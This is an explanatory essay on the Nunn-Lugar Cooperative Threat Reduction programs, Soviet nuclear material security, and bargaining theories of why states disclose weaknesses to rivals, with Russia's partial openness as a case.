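# Why post-Soviet Russia showed the United States its nuclear security weaknesses, and whether a state losing control of AI could do the same

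## The Soviet collapse and the Nunn-Lugar programs

Under the Nunn-Lugar programs, also known as Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet Union. The programs began with a law of December 1991 and are named after two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Russia received money, equipment and expertise from its former enemy, and in exchange let American officials and scientists see how poorly it guarded some of its nuclear material. Governments usually hide such weaknesses, especially from rivals. Russia continued to hide a good deal, and most of the openness was over by the end of 2014. A government that is losing control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system may have to decide whether to tell a rival, and Russia's openness is still one of the few precedents for that choice.

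### What the Soviet Union left behind

Moscow kept the size of the Soviet nuclear arsenal secret, so published estimates differ. *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan 2014), the Defense Department's official history of the programs, puts the arsenal at about 27,000 weapons in 1991. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero 1995) gives about 32,000 for mid-1993, more than half of them in storage or awaiting disassembly.

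Tactical weapons, meant for the battlefield, were apparently spread over all fifteen Soviet republics. Long-range strategic weapons, aimed chiefly at the United States, were in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016) says the number in its title includes only strategic warheads. Russia brought the tactical warheads back by June 1992 and the last strategic ones by the end of 1996, so it became responsible for securing the old Soviet arsenal.

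Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium, to sustain a nuclear explosion. Uranium counts as highly enriched when more than 20 percent of it is the isotope uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and chemical plants then separate it out. The Soviet Union had produced roughly 1,200 metric tons of HEU and 200 of plutonium, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress.

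The International Atomic Energy Agency's working figures for one bomb are 25 kilograms of HEU or 8 kilograms of plutonium. By those figures, the Soviet stock was enough for about 48,000 uranium bombs and 25,000 plutonium ones. A bomb may need even less. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory when the Soviet Union fell, spoke of about six kilograms of plutonium in an interview with Phippen in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2020). De Andreis and Calogero thought four kilograms was enough for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the material together. Much of the stock was also outside weapons. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) estimated that about 650 metric tons of HEU and plutonium was in forms attractive to thieves.

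Ten closed cities formed the core of the complex. Soviet officials had kept them off maps and out of public documents (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Soviet Closed Cities*, 2017), and together they reportedly had 705,800 inhabitants. Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk) designed the warheads. Three other cities built warheads and five produced HEU or plutonium; two of those five also made warhead components (Bukharin, *Stewards and Custodians*, 1999). But the material had long since spread beyond the closed cities. GAO counted 80 to 100 civilian, naval and weapons-related sites across the former Soviet Union. More than 20 Russian research institutes held weapon-grade material, and only two of them were in closed cities (*Consolidating fissile materials in Russia's nuclear complex*, 2009).

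The collapse also raised concerns about people with nuclear weapons expertise. De Andreis and Calogero cite a CIA estimate that about 900,000 Soviet citizens, civilian and military, had clearance to work with nuclear weapons. Perhaps 2,000 of them knew warhead design in detail. An American official estimated in 1992 that only 100 to 200 could have directed a whole weapons program from design to deployment. There were few such people to track, but losing them would have been very dangerous.

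### A security system made of people

The Soviet method of protecting all this worked, as far as anyone knows. It used little technology, relying instead on secret locations, close surveillance of staff and severe punishment. Because the borders were closed, a thief could hardly leave the country and had no black market to sell to. The state also paid staff well. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Sites Safety Refuted*, people called the residents of the closed cities "chocolate eaters" because they lived so much better than everyone else.

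Soviet planners designed nuclear security mainly to stop foreigners. The declassified American paper of November 1994 in The Black Vault's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (2020) described a system that isolated materials and specialists and was meant to keep out external threats, often American spies and saboteurs. Theft by an employee was "virtually unthinkable", according to the Director of Central Intelligence's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002) on Russian nuclear security. Good pay, informers and closed borders made this a reasonable assumption.

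The Soviet Union had built no system for detecting theft of nuclear material. A paper "passport" travelled with each batch, and a copy stayed behind. Once a year, managers took inventory from the books, by monetary value, without measuring the material. Russian officials told American colleagues that every manager also kept an unrecorded surplus, built up from the losses that the rules allowed, to cover any shortfall. Theft from that surplus would not have shown up in the official records. Some sites that GAO staff visited in March 1995 had no comprehensive inventory, so their managers could not have shown that nothing was missing.

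The collapse weakened the system's controls on people but left its paper records in place. Nuclear workers lost their privileges early. In late spring 1993, staff at Arzamas and Chelyabinsk held protest rallies after two months without pay, and a diplomat quoted in The Moscow Times put a top scientist's salary at about $143 a month. Guards fared no better, and hunger strikes by workers closed a warhead storage site in 1997. Surveillance loosened, and scientists who had spent their lives in closed cities could travel. A liberal exit law took effect in Russia in January 1993, although people who knew state secrets could still face a five-year ban on leaving. Border police had lost much of their control, the state had lost its monopoly on foreign trade, and Russia had no real customs service to make up for these losses. Most employees endured this with great patience, and Hecker credits their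 patriotism with preventing the feared exodus of bomb designers. But the system now depended on that patience because it had so few detectors and reliable records.

### A warhead and a canister

Loose fissile material became easier to steal than warheads. A warhead is a single object that guards can count, so they would notice a missing one at the next check. A Soviet general claimed in 1991 that every warhead and its principal components carried serial numbers, which let inspectors follow each from production to dismantlement. The Soviet control system also had built-in technical safeguards meant to prevent unauthorized use. American officials believed that Russia's Defense Ministry protected its warheads better than other bodies protected loose material. GAO reported that belief without examining the ministry's systems, so the belief deserves some caution. The Director of Central Intelligence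 warned in 2002 that warhead security might also fail against a knowledgeable insider working with criminals or terrorists.

A canister of HEU is not a finished weapon, but it is much easier to steal unnoticed. Bukharin (1998) explained why in *Securing Russia's HEU Stocks*. Fresh HEU is only weakly radioactive, so people can handle it without heavy shielding, and ordinary radiation detectors at a gate may miss it. One or two people can carry a typical container. Many employees are authorized to handle the material, and where security is lax, a worker can carry some out in a pocket or a glove. Thefts are harder to detect in a processing plant than in a store of sealed cans, which are easy to count. Some of the uranium in a plant always ends up in scrap, waste and spills, and measurement error grows with the amount of material processed, so a small theft can go undetected. One engineer removed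 about 1.5 kilograms in 50 to 60 thefts of 25 to 30 grams, each too small to stand out. An unsophisticated bomb maker is also more likely to choose HEU than plutonium, because it is easier to process and allows a simpler weapon design.

The remedy is called material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). Protection means fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards, which keep outsiders away from the material and make it harder for insiders to remove it. Control covers daily handling, such as who may enter a vault, whether two people must be present, and what the exit monitors detect. Accounting is the measured record of how much material there is and where it is. The Soviet Union had plenty of guards and fences. The main things Russian sites lacked were equipment to catch an employee carrying material out and records good enough to reveal the loss afterwards.

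### The law of 1991

Nunn and Lugar made their proposal in November 1991, three months after a failed coup in Moscow. They attached it to the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991* as Title II, the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*. The Senate passed it 86 to 8, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on December 12. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already asked for Western help in dismantling nuclear weapons, and Congress recorded the request in the law.

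Congress feared that the arsenal would be split among successor states in an unsafe or destabilizing way, that someone would seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its components, and that weapons or know-how would leave Soviet territory. It therefore allowed spending to destroy weapons, to move and safeguard them in connection with their destruction, and to establish safeguards against their spread. The law's wording focused on weapons, but concern about loose uranium and plutonium grew over the next few years, and the programs grew with it.

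Congress let the president transfer up to $400 million from the Defense Department's existing funds for fiscal year 1992 and put the department in charge of the program. Opponents called the plan foreign aid, and some argued it would free Soviet money for building new weapons. Senator Joseph Biden answered that the United States would be "assisting ourselves".

Before the United States could provide any aid, the president had to certify that the recipient was committed to, among other things, investing substantial resources of its own in the work, complying with arms control agreements, not reusing fissile components from destroyed warheads in new ones, and helping Americans verify the destruction. The law also favored American technology and technicians wherever feasible. From the start, then, a government could not take much of the aid without letting Americans in to deliver it and check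 on it.

Spending began slowly, even though money was available. GAO's *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) reported that most of the $400 million still had no specific project in July 1992. Washington first had to negotiate an "umbrella agreement" with each recipient on the legal status of American personnel and the customs treatment of American equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012), mistrust and Russian secrecy complicated these talks, and the need to coordinate policy among several American agencies slowed the program further. By the end of fiscal year 1995, the Defense Department had committed $59 million to material protection, control, and accounting (MPC&A) in four countries and spent about $4 million of it.

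### Who did what

The Defense Department came to handle the weapons side of the work. It helped to destroy missiles, bombers, submarines and their launchers, supplied armored blankets and safer railcars for moving warheads, and paid for fences and alarms at warhead storage sites. It also helped to build a large storage facility at Mayak, in the Urals, for fissile material from dismantled warheads.

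The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, took on MPC&A. Formal government-to-government projects began under a 1993 agreement, with Defense Department money, audit rights and a requirement to buy American where feasible. In April 1994 the Energy Department added lab-to-lab cooperation, in which American laboratories worked directly with Russian nuclear facilities outside the formal agreements and could buy from other suppliers. All of MPC&A moved to the Energy Department in fiscal year 1996. The departments' roles still overlapped somewhat, since Energy later secured some naval warhead sites as well. The State Department paid for research grants that kept weapons scientists employed at home. Strictly speaking, CTR is the name of the Defense Department's share, but many people use it, like "Nunn-Lugar", for all of these programs.

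Russia's side involved more organizations, and they did not all report to the same head. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom, took over the Soviet nuclear industry in January 1992, with 151 enterprises and more than a million employees. It ran the weapons complex in the closed cities, and its work later passed to the state corporation Rosatom. Finished warheads belonged to the Defense Ministry, whose 12th Main Directorate stored, maintained and moved them. The navy also had warheads, and it held large stocks of HEU as reactor fuel. In 1992 it was operating more than 320 reactors, most of them in submarines. The Kurchatov Institute, a Moscow research center that used HEU in its reactors, belonged to neither ministry and became an early partner in lab-to-lab work.

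The Federal Security Service (FSB), the main domestic successor of the KGB and the guardian of state secrets, watched over all of them. The CIA's *Cold War Atomic Intel* describes how the Soviet Union had long used layers of restricted access, counterintelligence and deception to keep foreign intelligence services away from its nuclear sites. The civilian regulator, Gosatomnadzor, had little power by comparison. In the mid-1990s it was short of staff and, by Russian officials' own account, had no professionals available.

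### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1991 | A coup against Gorbachev fails in Moscow. |
| December 1991 | Bush signs the Nunn-Lugar law, and the Soviet Union dissolves two weeks later. |
| 1993 | The Defense Department adopts the name Cooperative Threat Reduction. |
| April 1994 | Lab-to-lab cooperation begins. |
| January 1995 | Minatom agrees to MPC&A work at five sites with HEU or plutonium. |
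| Fiscal year 1996 | MPC&A moves from the Defense Department to the Energy Department. |
| End of 1996 | The last strategic warheads outside Russia have left Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. |
| February 2003 | New agreements give Americans a degree of access to warhead storage sites. |
| February 2005 | Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, meeting in Bratislava, agree to speed up security work at those sites. |
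| End of 2008 | The two American departments complete their planned upgrades there. |
| 2014 | Russia seizes Crimea, and by December most of the nuclear security cooperation has ended. |
| December 19, 2014 | The U.S. Congress repeals the 1991 act and puts a new CTR statute in its place. |
| Since 2015 | CTR continues, mainly in countries other than Russia. |

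## Why states hide weakness, and when revealing it can pay

Most governments would have kept quiet about the unpaid guards and missing inventories at Russia's nuclear sites in the early 1990s. Theories of bargaining and disclosure explain why, and when a government can gain by telling a rival about its weaknesses. They do not establish Russian leaders' own reasons for doing so.

### Four kinds of admission

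A government that admits a problem to a rival may be doing any of four things, and it can expect a different response to each.

In a vulnerability disclosure, a state admits a weakness that has not led to any known loss, such as a vault with no exit monitor. The admission is useful because there is still time to install the monitor, but a hostile party can use the gap until someone does.

A state may admit an accident, such as the loss of a canister of uranium. This kind of incident notification comes after the harm has begun. By then, staying silent protects the state less, because the thief already knows about the security gap and the loss may come to light anyway. The state's rival also has more reason to want the news at once, since the canister could be on its way to the rival's territory.

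Admitting a broken promise is usually more dangerous. If a government has built a weapon it agreed not to build, its rival will probably think of punishment before help, and the agreement may not survive.

A government may also reveal a capability its rival did not know about. That might deter an attack, but it gives the rival time to prepare.

Outsiders easily mistake one reason for secrecy for another, sometimes with serious consequences. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) describes such a mistake over Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing international inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which protected him. The main reason was Saddam's fear that the United States, which was trying to have him overthrown,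 would learn how to get past his guards. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had broken its promise to disarm and was hiding weapons.

### Bargaining with private information

The usual explanation of such secrecy comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle of why wars happen. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both expect an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and any split that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is certain it would win, war is worth $80 to each, and no division of the $100 can give both that much.

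Two rational governments can disagree this much only if each knows things about itself that the other does not. They could correct their estimates by exchanging this private information, but Fearon argues that they don't because each also wants the larger share of what is in dispute. A state can win concessions or deter later challenges by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. It may instead hide real strength if showing it would expose its forces or spoil a surprise attack.

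A visible weakness leads a rival to think it can offer less. The damage can also spread to other disputes. Fearon notes that a leader may fight a damaging war rather than make a concession, for fear that other states would conclude that he has a lot to lose by using force. A rival who hears about badly guarded uranium can draw conclusions about the state's finances, its discipline and its hold over its own officials, even though the poor security does not make its army fight worse.

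Talk does little to solve the problem. In Fearon's model, one state announces what it would fight for, and the other then decides how much to take. If a tough announcement made the second state take less, the first would make one whatever it intended. The second state knows this, so it ignores the announcement and takes as much as it would have anyway. Similarly, Russian warnings over Serbia had little effect in Berlin in July 1914. The German secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops.

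An admission of weakness seems to pass that test. It costs the speaker bargaining power, so why would a strong state fake one?

### Feigned weakness and real helplessness

One reason is surprise. In late November 1950, the American-led United Nations command in Korea believed that its more than 440,000 troops faced about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid by day and had orders to stand still whenever an aircraft passed over. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, asks why China hid this army when showing it might have stopped the American advance without a fight.

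He answers that a strong state wants to look strong during negotiations but also wants to face an unprepared enemy if the talks fail, and these aims are incompatible. In his model, a state makes a demand, and its rival accepts or rejects it. A rival that rejects it must also decide whether to buy extra arms before the war begins, which is worthwhile only against a strong opponent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra arms cost 10 percent of what is at stake and raise the rival's chance of winning by 5 percentage points against a weak opponent and 25 against a strong one. The rival will then arm only if it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is above 25 percent. A strong state may keep that estimate below 25 percent by making the same modest demand a weak state would. It gets less if the rival accepts, but an easier war if the rival refuses. In equilibrium, strong states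 do this some of the time, so a rival cannot treat the absence of threats as proof of weakness.

This motive applies less to nuclear storage, because a state gains no advantage in battle by pretending that its vaults are poorly secured. But Slantchev's result means we can't assume that admissions of weakness are always sincere, and a state could have other reasons to fake one, such as getting money.

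Real weakness can also be useful. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, observed that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". A government that cannot collect taxes, control its balance of payments or unite to defend itself may receive help that others would refuse if it could manage its own affairs. Schelling compares such a government to a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Refusing help is sensible if the other party will then help himself. But if he cannot, refusal leads to disaster, and anyone who would share the harm has a reason to help.

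Only some weaknesses help a state in a negotiation. A rival does not want to repair a state's weak army, but it may want to help secure a poorly locked store of bomb material, because a thief might use the material against it. The rival must also be able to see that the state cannot fix the problem itself. Schelling thought that true claims have an advantage because they are easier to prove than false ones. For example, a reputable doctor can confirm that a man is ill, and audited books can show that he is poor.

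### What a rival can infer from silence

If true claims are easy to prove, hiding a weakness may not achieve anything. Two economists showed in 1981 that under certain conditions it achieves nothing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or be vague, but cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards at no cost. Suppose the seller promises at least six apples. A sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers conclude that an unlabeled box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so prints the true number on the label.

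Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, finds the same for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman leaves out is very bad, so the salesman does best to tell everything. This result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect when something is missing.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it would apply to vaults as well as apples. Suppose inspections are free and harmless, and a rival knows only that a state's vaults are equally likely to deserve any grade from 1 (terrible) to 4 (excellent). If every state refused inspectors, the rival would assume an average of 2.5, so a state with a 4 would do better to let them in. The average among those still refusing would then be 2, so a state with a 3 would also open its doors. That would leave an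 average of 1.5, and a state with a 2 would follow. Only states with a 1 would still refuse, so their refusal would reveal their grade.

Rival governments plainly do not behave like this. Inspections have costs and can do harm, and accounting researchers have studied what happens when disclosure is costly. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, a manager knows the value of an asset and chooses whether to disclose it. According to Zhu's lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, the manager discloses anything above a threshold and withholds anything below it, and the threshold exists because disclosure is costly.

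In the apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and a label costs the seller as much as ten apples. A seller with 20 apples who prints a label keeps the value of 10. Without a label, the box sells for the average value of the unlabeled boxes, which hold from 0 to 20 apples, so the seller also gets the value of 10. Sellers with more than 20 apples will therefore print labels, and sellers with fewer will not. Buyers can no longer assume that an unlabeled box is empty.

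When a state reveals a weakness, the largest part of what it expects to lose usually comes from its rival using the information. This expected loss is probably greater for a state with poorly secured vaults, because it has more weaknesses for a rival to exploit. The states that most need help may therefore also have the most to fear from asking for it.

Silence can also persist when disclosure is free. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders cannot tell whether the manager has any information to release. In the apple example with free labels, if half the sellers have never counted their apples, a box without a label may come from a seller who does not know the count. Averaging over the possibilities, buyers will pay for about 41 apples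 when they see no label, so a seller who has counted fewer than 41 can hide among those who have not counted.

This describes fairly well the Russian sites that lacked a full inventory. A foreign government could not infer a theft from a manager's silence there, because an honest manager who did not know whether anything was missing would also have said nothing.

Grossman's result also applies only to claims that anyone can check. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but a third party can't easily test a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A state's claim that its warheads are safe is closer to the doctor's. Where quality is hard to verify, Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty against breakdown instead. States can offer at most a weak warranty, because no court would make a government pay out on it.

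### Openness that endangers the one who grants it

Coe and Vaynman studied the risks of openness in a setting much closer to Russia's. They asked why arms control is so rare, given that arming is expensive and inspections could reveal cheating. In their model, one state may secretly arm, and its rival may respond by attacking or building its own weapons. The first state can admit inspectors, but an agreement is possible only if they see enough to make secret arming not worth the risk, and little enough that their government still prefers the agreement to using what it has learned.

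As a made-up example, suppose the rival needs at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. A deal is possible if the inspected state can safely allow inspections that give a 70 percent chance, but not if anything above 40 percent would expose its defenses. More goodwill toward the agreement would not help much. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is that the inspecting state cannot bind itself not to exploit the other things it sees.

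Britain was in this position between the world wars. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspection might reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen. It considered some stocks so low that the risk was acceptable only while other countries did not know about them. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". The cabinet also worried about what France would learn. Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and French inspectors would have seen how poorly equipped it was to keep that promise. Britain resisted inspections, and the powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

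The severity of the problem depends on which secrets are kept in the same place. Inspecting a civilian factory gives away little if newspapers already report on it, but inspecting a military base may reveal the number of weapons, the condition of the troops and the routes past the guards. Inspectors must also look more closely when what they are checking resembles ordinary equipment. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Russia's closed cities were close to the worst case, since several of them held fissile material behind the same fences as warhead design or production.

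Careful design can limit what inspections reveal. In the first US-Soviet negotiations over intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the Americans proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to a single production site. They devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This arrangement was enough for the two countries to agree to the treaty of 1987.

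Soviet leaders had also come to see inspections as less dangerous. According to memoirs and Politburo records, they had concluded that their military opposed inspections more to conceal waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. Governments probably often overestimate the danger of inspections, because the officers who would be embarrassed by one usually also advise on how dangerous it would be.

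Coe and Vaynman also consider handing the inspections to a third party, which would report only whether the state had kept its word. Both sides would have to trust it, and each might fear that the other had placed spies in it, as the CIA did with the inspection teams in Iraq.

Their theory is about promises not to arm, and it needs a change before it can apply to paid disclosure. They assume that nothing inspectors learn can benefit the inspected state, because the state would already have published anything that did. That assumption is reasonable for arms control but less well suited to a vulnerable vault, since news of the vault hurts the state if the rival exploits it and benefits the state if the rival sends help. The state has to decide whether to reveal the weakness before it knows how the rival will respond.

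### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A state has a badly guarded vault. If it tells its rival, the rival can supply equipment that lowers the chance of a theft by 6 percentage points. A theft would do 100 units of harm to the state and 200 to the rival, because the thieves are more likely to use the material against the rival. The equipment is therefore worth 6 units to the state and 12 to the rival. Supplying it costs the rival 5. Revealing the vault sets the state back 9, because its weakness can be exploited and its prestige falls.

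| What the state does | Gain to the state | Gain to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weakness and leaves the vault as it is | 0 | 0 |
| Discloses it and receives only the equipment | 6 − 9 = −3 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Discloses it and also receives a payment of 5 | −3 + 5 = 2 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Keeps it secret and buys the same fix for 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 12 |

If the state is offered only free equipment, it hides the weakness, because accepting the offer would leave it 3 worse off. Disclosure would still produce a combined gain of 4, since the other side would gain 7. Additional compensation worth more than 3 and less than 7 would therefore leave both sides better off. This could be cash, contracts, a political concession or anything else the state values.

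A bargain is possible when the fall in the risk of theft, multiplied by the two sides' combined loss from a theft, exceeds the state's expected loss from exploitation plus the cost of the help. Here, the benefit is 6 percent of 300, or 18, and the exploitation loss and the help total 14, so the margin is thin. If the equipment cut the risk by only 4 points, the benefit would be 12, and no payment could make disclosure worthwhile for both sides. The same would be true if the state expected to lose 14 from exploitation instead of 9, because the total would rise to 19. A rival that cannot credibly promise restraint may therefore lose a deal that it wants.

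The bargaining is different in the last row of the table, where the state can buy the fix for 5 and gain 1 by doing so in secret. The rival then gets the full 12 for free, which is better than any deal it could make, so a rival that expects this will not pay. The state can threaten to leave the vault unguarded, but the threat is not credible, because carrying it out would leave the state 1 worse off.

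Now suppose the fix costs the state 8, perhaps because it cannot make the equipment and is short of foreign currency. It would lose 2 by paying for the fix without help, so its rival can believe it when it says it will not act alone. This is a numerical example of Schelling's helpless government, where being poor gives the state a bargaining position.

The example also suggests that disclosure may not be necessary. The rival could send this state 5 in cash and never look at the vault. If the state spent the money as intended, it would gain 3 and the rival 7. Both would do better than the 2 each they get from paid disclosure, because nobody would learn anything worth exploiting. But the state would do better still by keeping the 5 and leaving the vault as it is. The rival asks to see the vault because it cannot trust the state with the cash. In this version of the example, that distrust leads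 to the exploitation cost of 9, which leaves both sides worse off.

A state and its rival may fail to agree on terms even when a deal would benefit both. Only the state knows that the harm from disclosure would be 9, and by Fearon's logic it has a reason to exaggerate. If it claims the harm would be 12, it can insist on a payment of at least 6. The rival has a reason to understate how much it fears a theft. If both go too far, they may reach no agreement.

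Whichever side goes first also risks being cheated. The rival may take the state's information without paying, or the state may take the payment and show nothing useful. Fearon calls this sort of difficulty a commitment problem, in which two sides cannot settle on a deal they both want because at least one would have reason to break it. They can address this by dividing the work into small pieces, one building at a time, with payment after each. Neither side then risks much at any one step, and each would lose future gains by cheating.

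### When weakness earns money

Payment also gives a state that used to pretend its vaults were secure a reason to exaggerate their weaknesses. Unlike Grossman's seller, who wants buyers to believe the box is full, an applicant for aid wants the donor to believe it is empty.

Enough exaggerators can ruin the arrangement for everyone. Suppose that half the states asking for help really have terrible vaults, where the equipment cuts the risk by 6 points, and the other half have tolerable ones, where it cuts the risk by only 2. The rival cannot tell them apart. The equipment is worth 8 to the rival on average and costs 5, so the rival can pay at most 3, which is the least that a state with terrible vaults will accept. If more than half the applicants are exaggerating, the rival will not pay enough, so the states in real need will stay silent and only the exaggerators will still want its money.

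The payer therefore wants an audit to confirm that the vault was as bad as the owner claimed and, later, that the equipment was installed there. Schelling's point about doctors and audited books helps the payer, because a state can show a real problem more easily than it can fake one. But auditors also learn things that the rival could exploit. If an audit costs the rival 1 and raises the state's exploitation cost from 9 to 11, the state must receive at least 5 and the rival can offer at most 6. That leaves room for a deal, but only a margin of 1. This raises a new version of Coe and Vaynman's question, which is how much an auditor can see before the audit does more harm than the fraud it prevents.

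Audits also miss cheating by a state that deliberately neglects its vaults to get aid. Schelling considered how a bargainer can profit from true statements being easier to prove than false ones, and his answer was to "make it true". A state could spend the guards' wages on something else, and the auditors would correctly report that the vault is as bad as the state says. It might also leave a few doors unrepaired so that the payments continue.

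The best defense is to make a state worse off when it neglects security. The 1991 American law moved toward this by requiring recipients to invest substantial resources of their own. Giving equipment instead of cash also leaves less to divert, although fences and cameras can still end up at the wrong site. The state also still bears part of the risk. In the example, it loses 100 if there is a theft, so each percentage point of risk it adds increases its expected loss by 1. It gains from neglect only if the extra aid exceeds that loss.

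### Conditions for disclosure to pay

A government can expect to gain by revealing a weakness to a rival under the following conditions. The first three are necessary in the worked example. The others determine how much the government stands to lose from exploitation and whether the two sides can trust each other enough to carry out the bargain.

1. The weakness endangers the rival as well. If it endangers only its owner, the rival has no reason to help and may be glad to see it continue.
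2. The owner will not fix it alone, and the rival knows this. The reason may be lack of money, equipment or skill. A rival that expects the owner to act anyway will wait.
3. The fall in risk is worth more to the two sides together than the help and the exploitation cost combined, and the rival adds enough to the help to cover what the owner would otherwise lose.
4. The rival can do little harm with what it learns. This is more likely if the weakness is far from other secrets and if the repair soon makes the information out of date.
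5. The rival can confirm that the weakness is real and that the help reaches it, without seeing much else.
6. The owner contributes enough, or still has enough to lose, that neglecting the problem for the sake of more aid would be a bad bargain.
7. Disclosure and payment can proceed in small steps, so that either side can stop if the other cheats.
8. The leaders who would gain from the help can overrule the officials who would only be embarrassed by it.

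## What Russia revealed and what it kept secret

Russian organizations differed widely in how much they showed the Americans. Some took them into a badly guarded building, while others would not say how many such buildings they had.

### Degrees of disclosure

A state can disclose a nuclear security weakness to five degrees. It can admit only that a problem exists, name the place, describe defects such as a missing alarm or a broken fence, let foreigners inspect the site, or hand over an inventory of what nuclear material it has, how much, and where.

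Each degree of disclosure usually gives a rival more to exploit than the one before. A bare admission is of little use to a thief or an enemy planner, but a visitor can see the route past the guards, and an inventory may list buildings the rival has never heard of. But states do not always go through the degrees in order. Russia's Defense Ministry told the Americans how much fencing its warhead storage sites needed, and only years later told them where the sites were.

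How much a state reveals also limits how much help a rival can give. The Energy Department wanted its teams inside buildings so that they could confirm what material was there, design a suitable security system, check the installation and see that the staff used it properly. At Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia, the American team did not verify the material. GAO reported in 2001 that the team had installed security systems around material that presented little risk.

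The table shows roughly how far Russia had gone by the start of 2001.

| What Russia held | Furthest degree of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Declared chemical weapons | Inventory, with international inspections |
| Naval reactor fuel | Entry to every building on the American list |
| Civilian nuclear sites | Entry to most buildings |
| Nuclear weapons complex | Entry to about a quarter of the buildings |
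| The four warhead assembly plants | Places named, no entry |
| Defense Ministry warhead stores | Some needs described, no list of places |
| Largest civilian biological laboratories | Entry |
| Military biological laboratories | No entry |

### Building 116 and the weapons laboratories

One of the worst weaknesses the Americans saw was in Moscow, where Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute held a large amount of highly enriched uranium. *Striking a Balance* (Talmadge, 2005) reports that for several years after the Cold War, only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman stood between the uranium and the people of Moscow.

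The institute let American scientists work there in 1994, and they had largely finished a new security system by the end of the year. The two governments held no formal negotiations over the building. White House and Energy Department officials toured it that December. In February 1995, nuclear experts from Minatom facilities all over Russia came to see the new equipment, so the institute also revealed its security problem to other Russians.

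Official negotiators were much less forthcoming. An American scientist told Talmadge that at government level the Russians "weren't about to admit officially that they had difficulties" in controlling nuclear material. After almost two years of talks, Minatom agreed in September 1993 to a model project at the Elektrostal fuel plant, on a production line for low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The plant also held thousands of kilograms of HEU, but Russian negotiators repeatedly refused to extend the work to material that could be used in weapons. Russia let the Americans into the plant, but in 2001 they still could not enter the buildings that held HEU.

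The two warhead design laboratories, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, fell between Building 116 and Elektrostal in openness. As the Soviet Union collapsed, their scientists invited colleagues from the American weapons laboratories to visit, and in early 1992 the directors of the Russian and American laboratories exchanged visits. Those first trips were largely symbolic. Each Russian site held more than a ton of HEU and more than a ton of plutonium. Security work began at Arzamas-16 in 1994 and at Chelyabinsk-70 in 1995.

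However, even in the closed cities Americans could enter, Russian law barred them from the most sensitive buildings. At Arzamas-16, the project team gave Russian staff equipment to install in some buildings the team could not enter, and had to rely on assurances that the staff had used it properly. Reviewers for the Energy Department found some improvement there but judged that the risk of theft remained high.

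### Buildings the Americans had not entered

By early 2001 the Energy Department had identified 252 buildings at 40 Russian sites that needed better protection for nuclear material. GAO published a count of the buildings that the department's teams had not been able to enter.

| Type of site | Buildings | Not entered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | 127 | 93 | 73% |
| Civilian sites | 89 | 11 | 12% |
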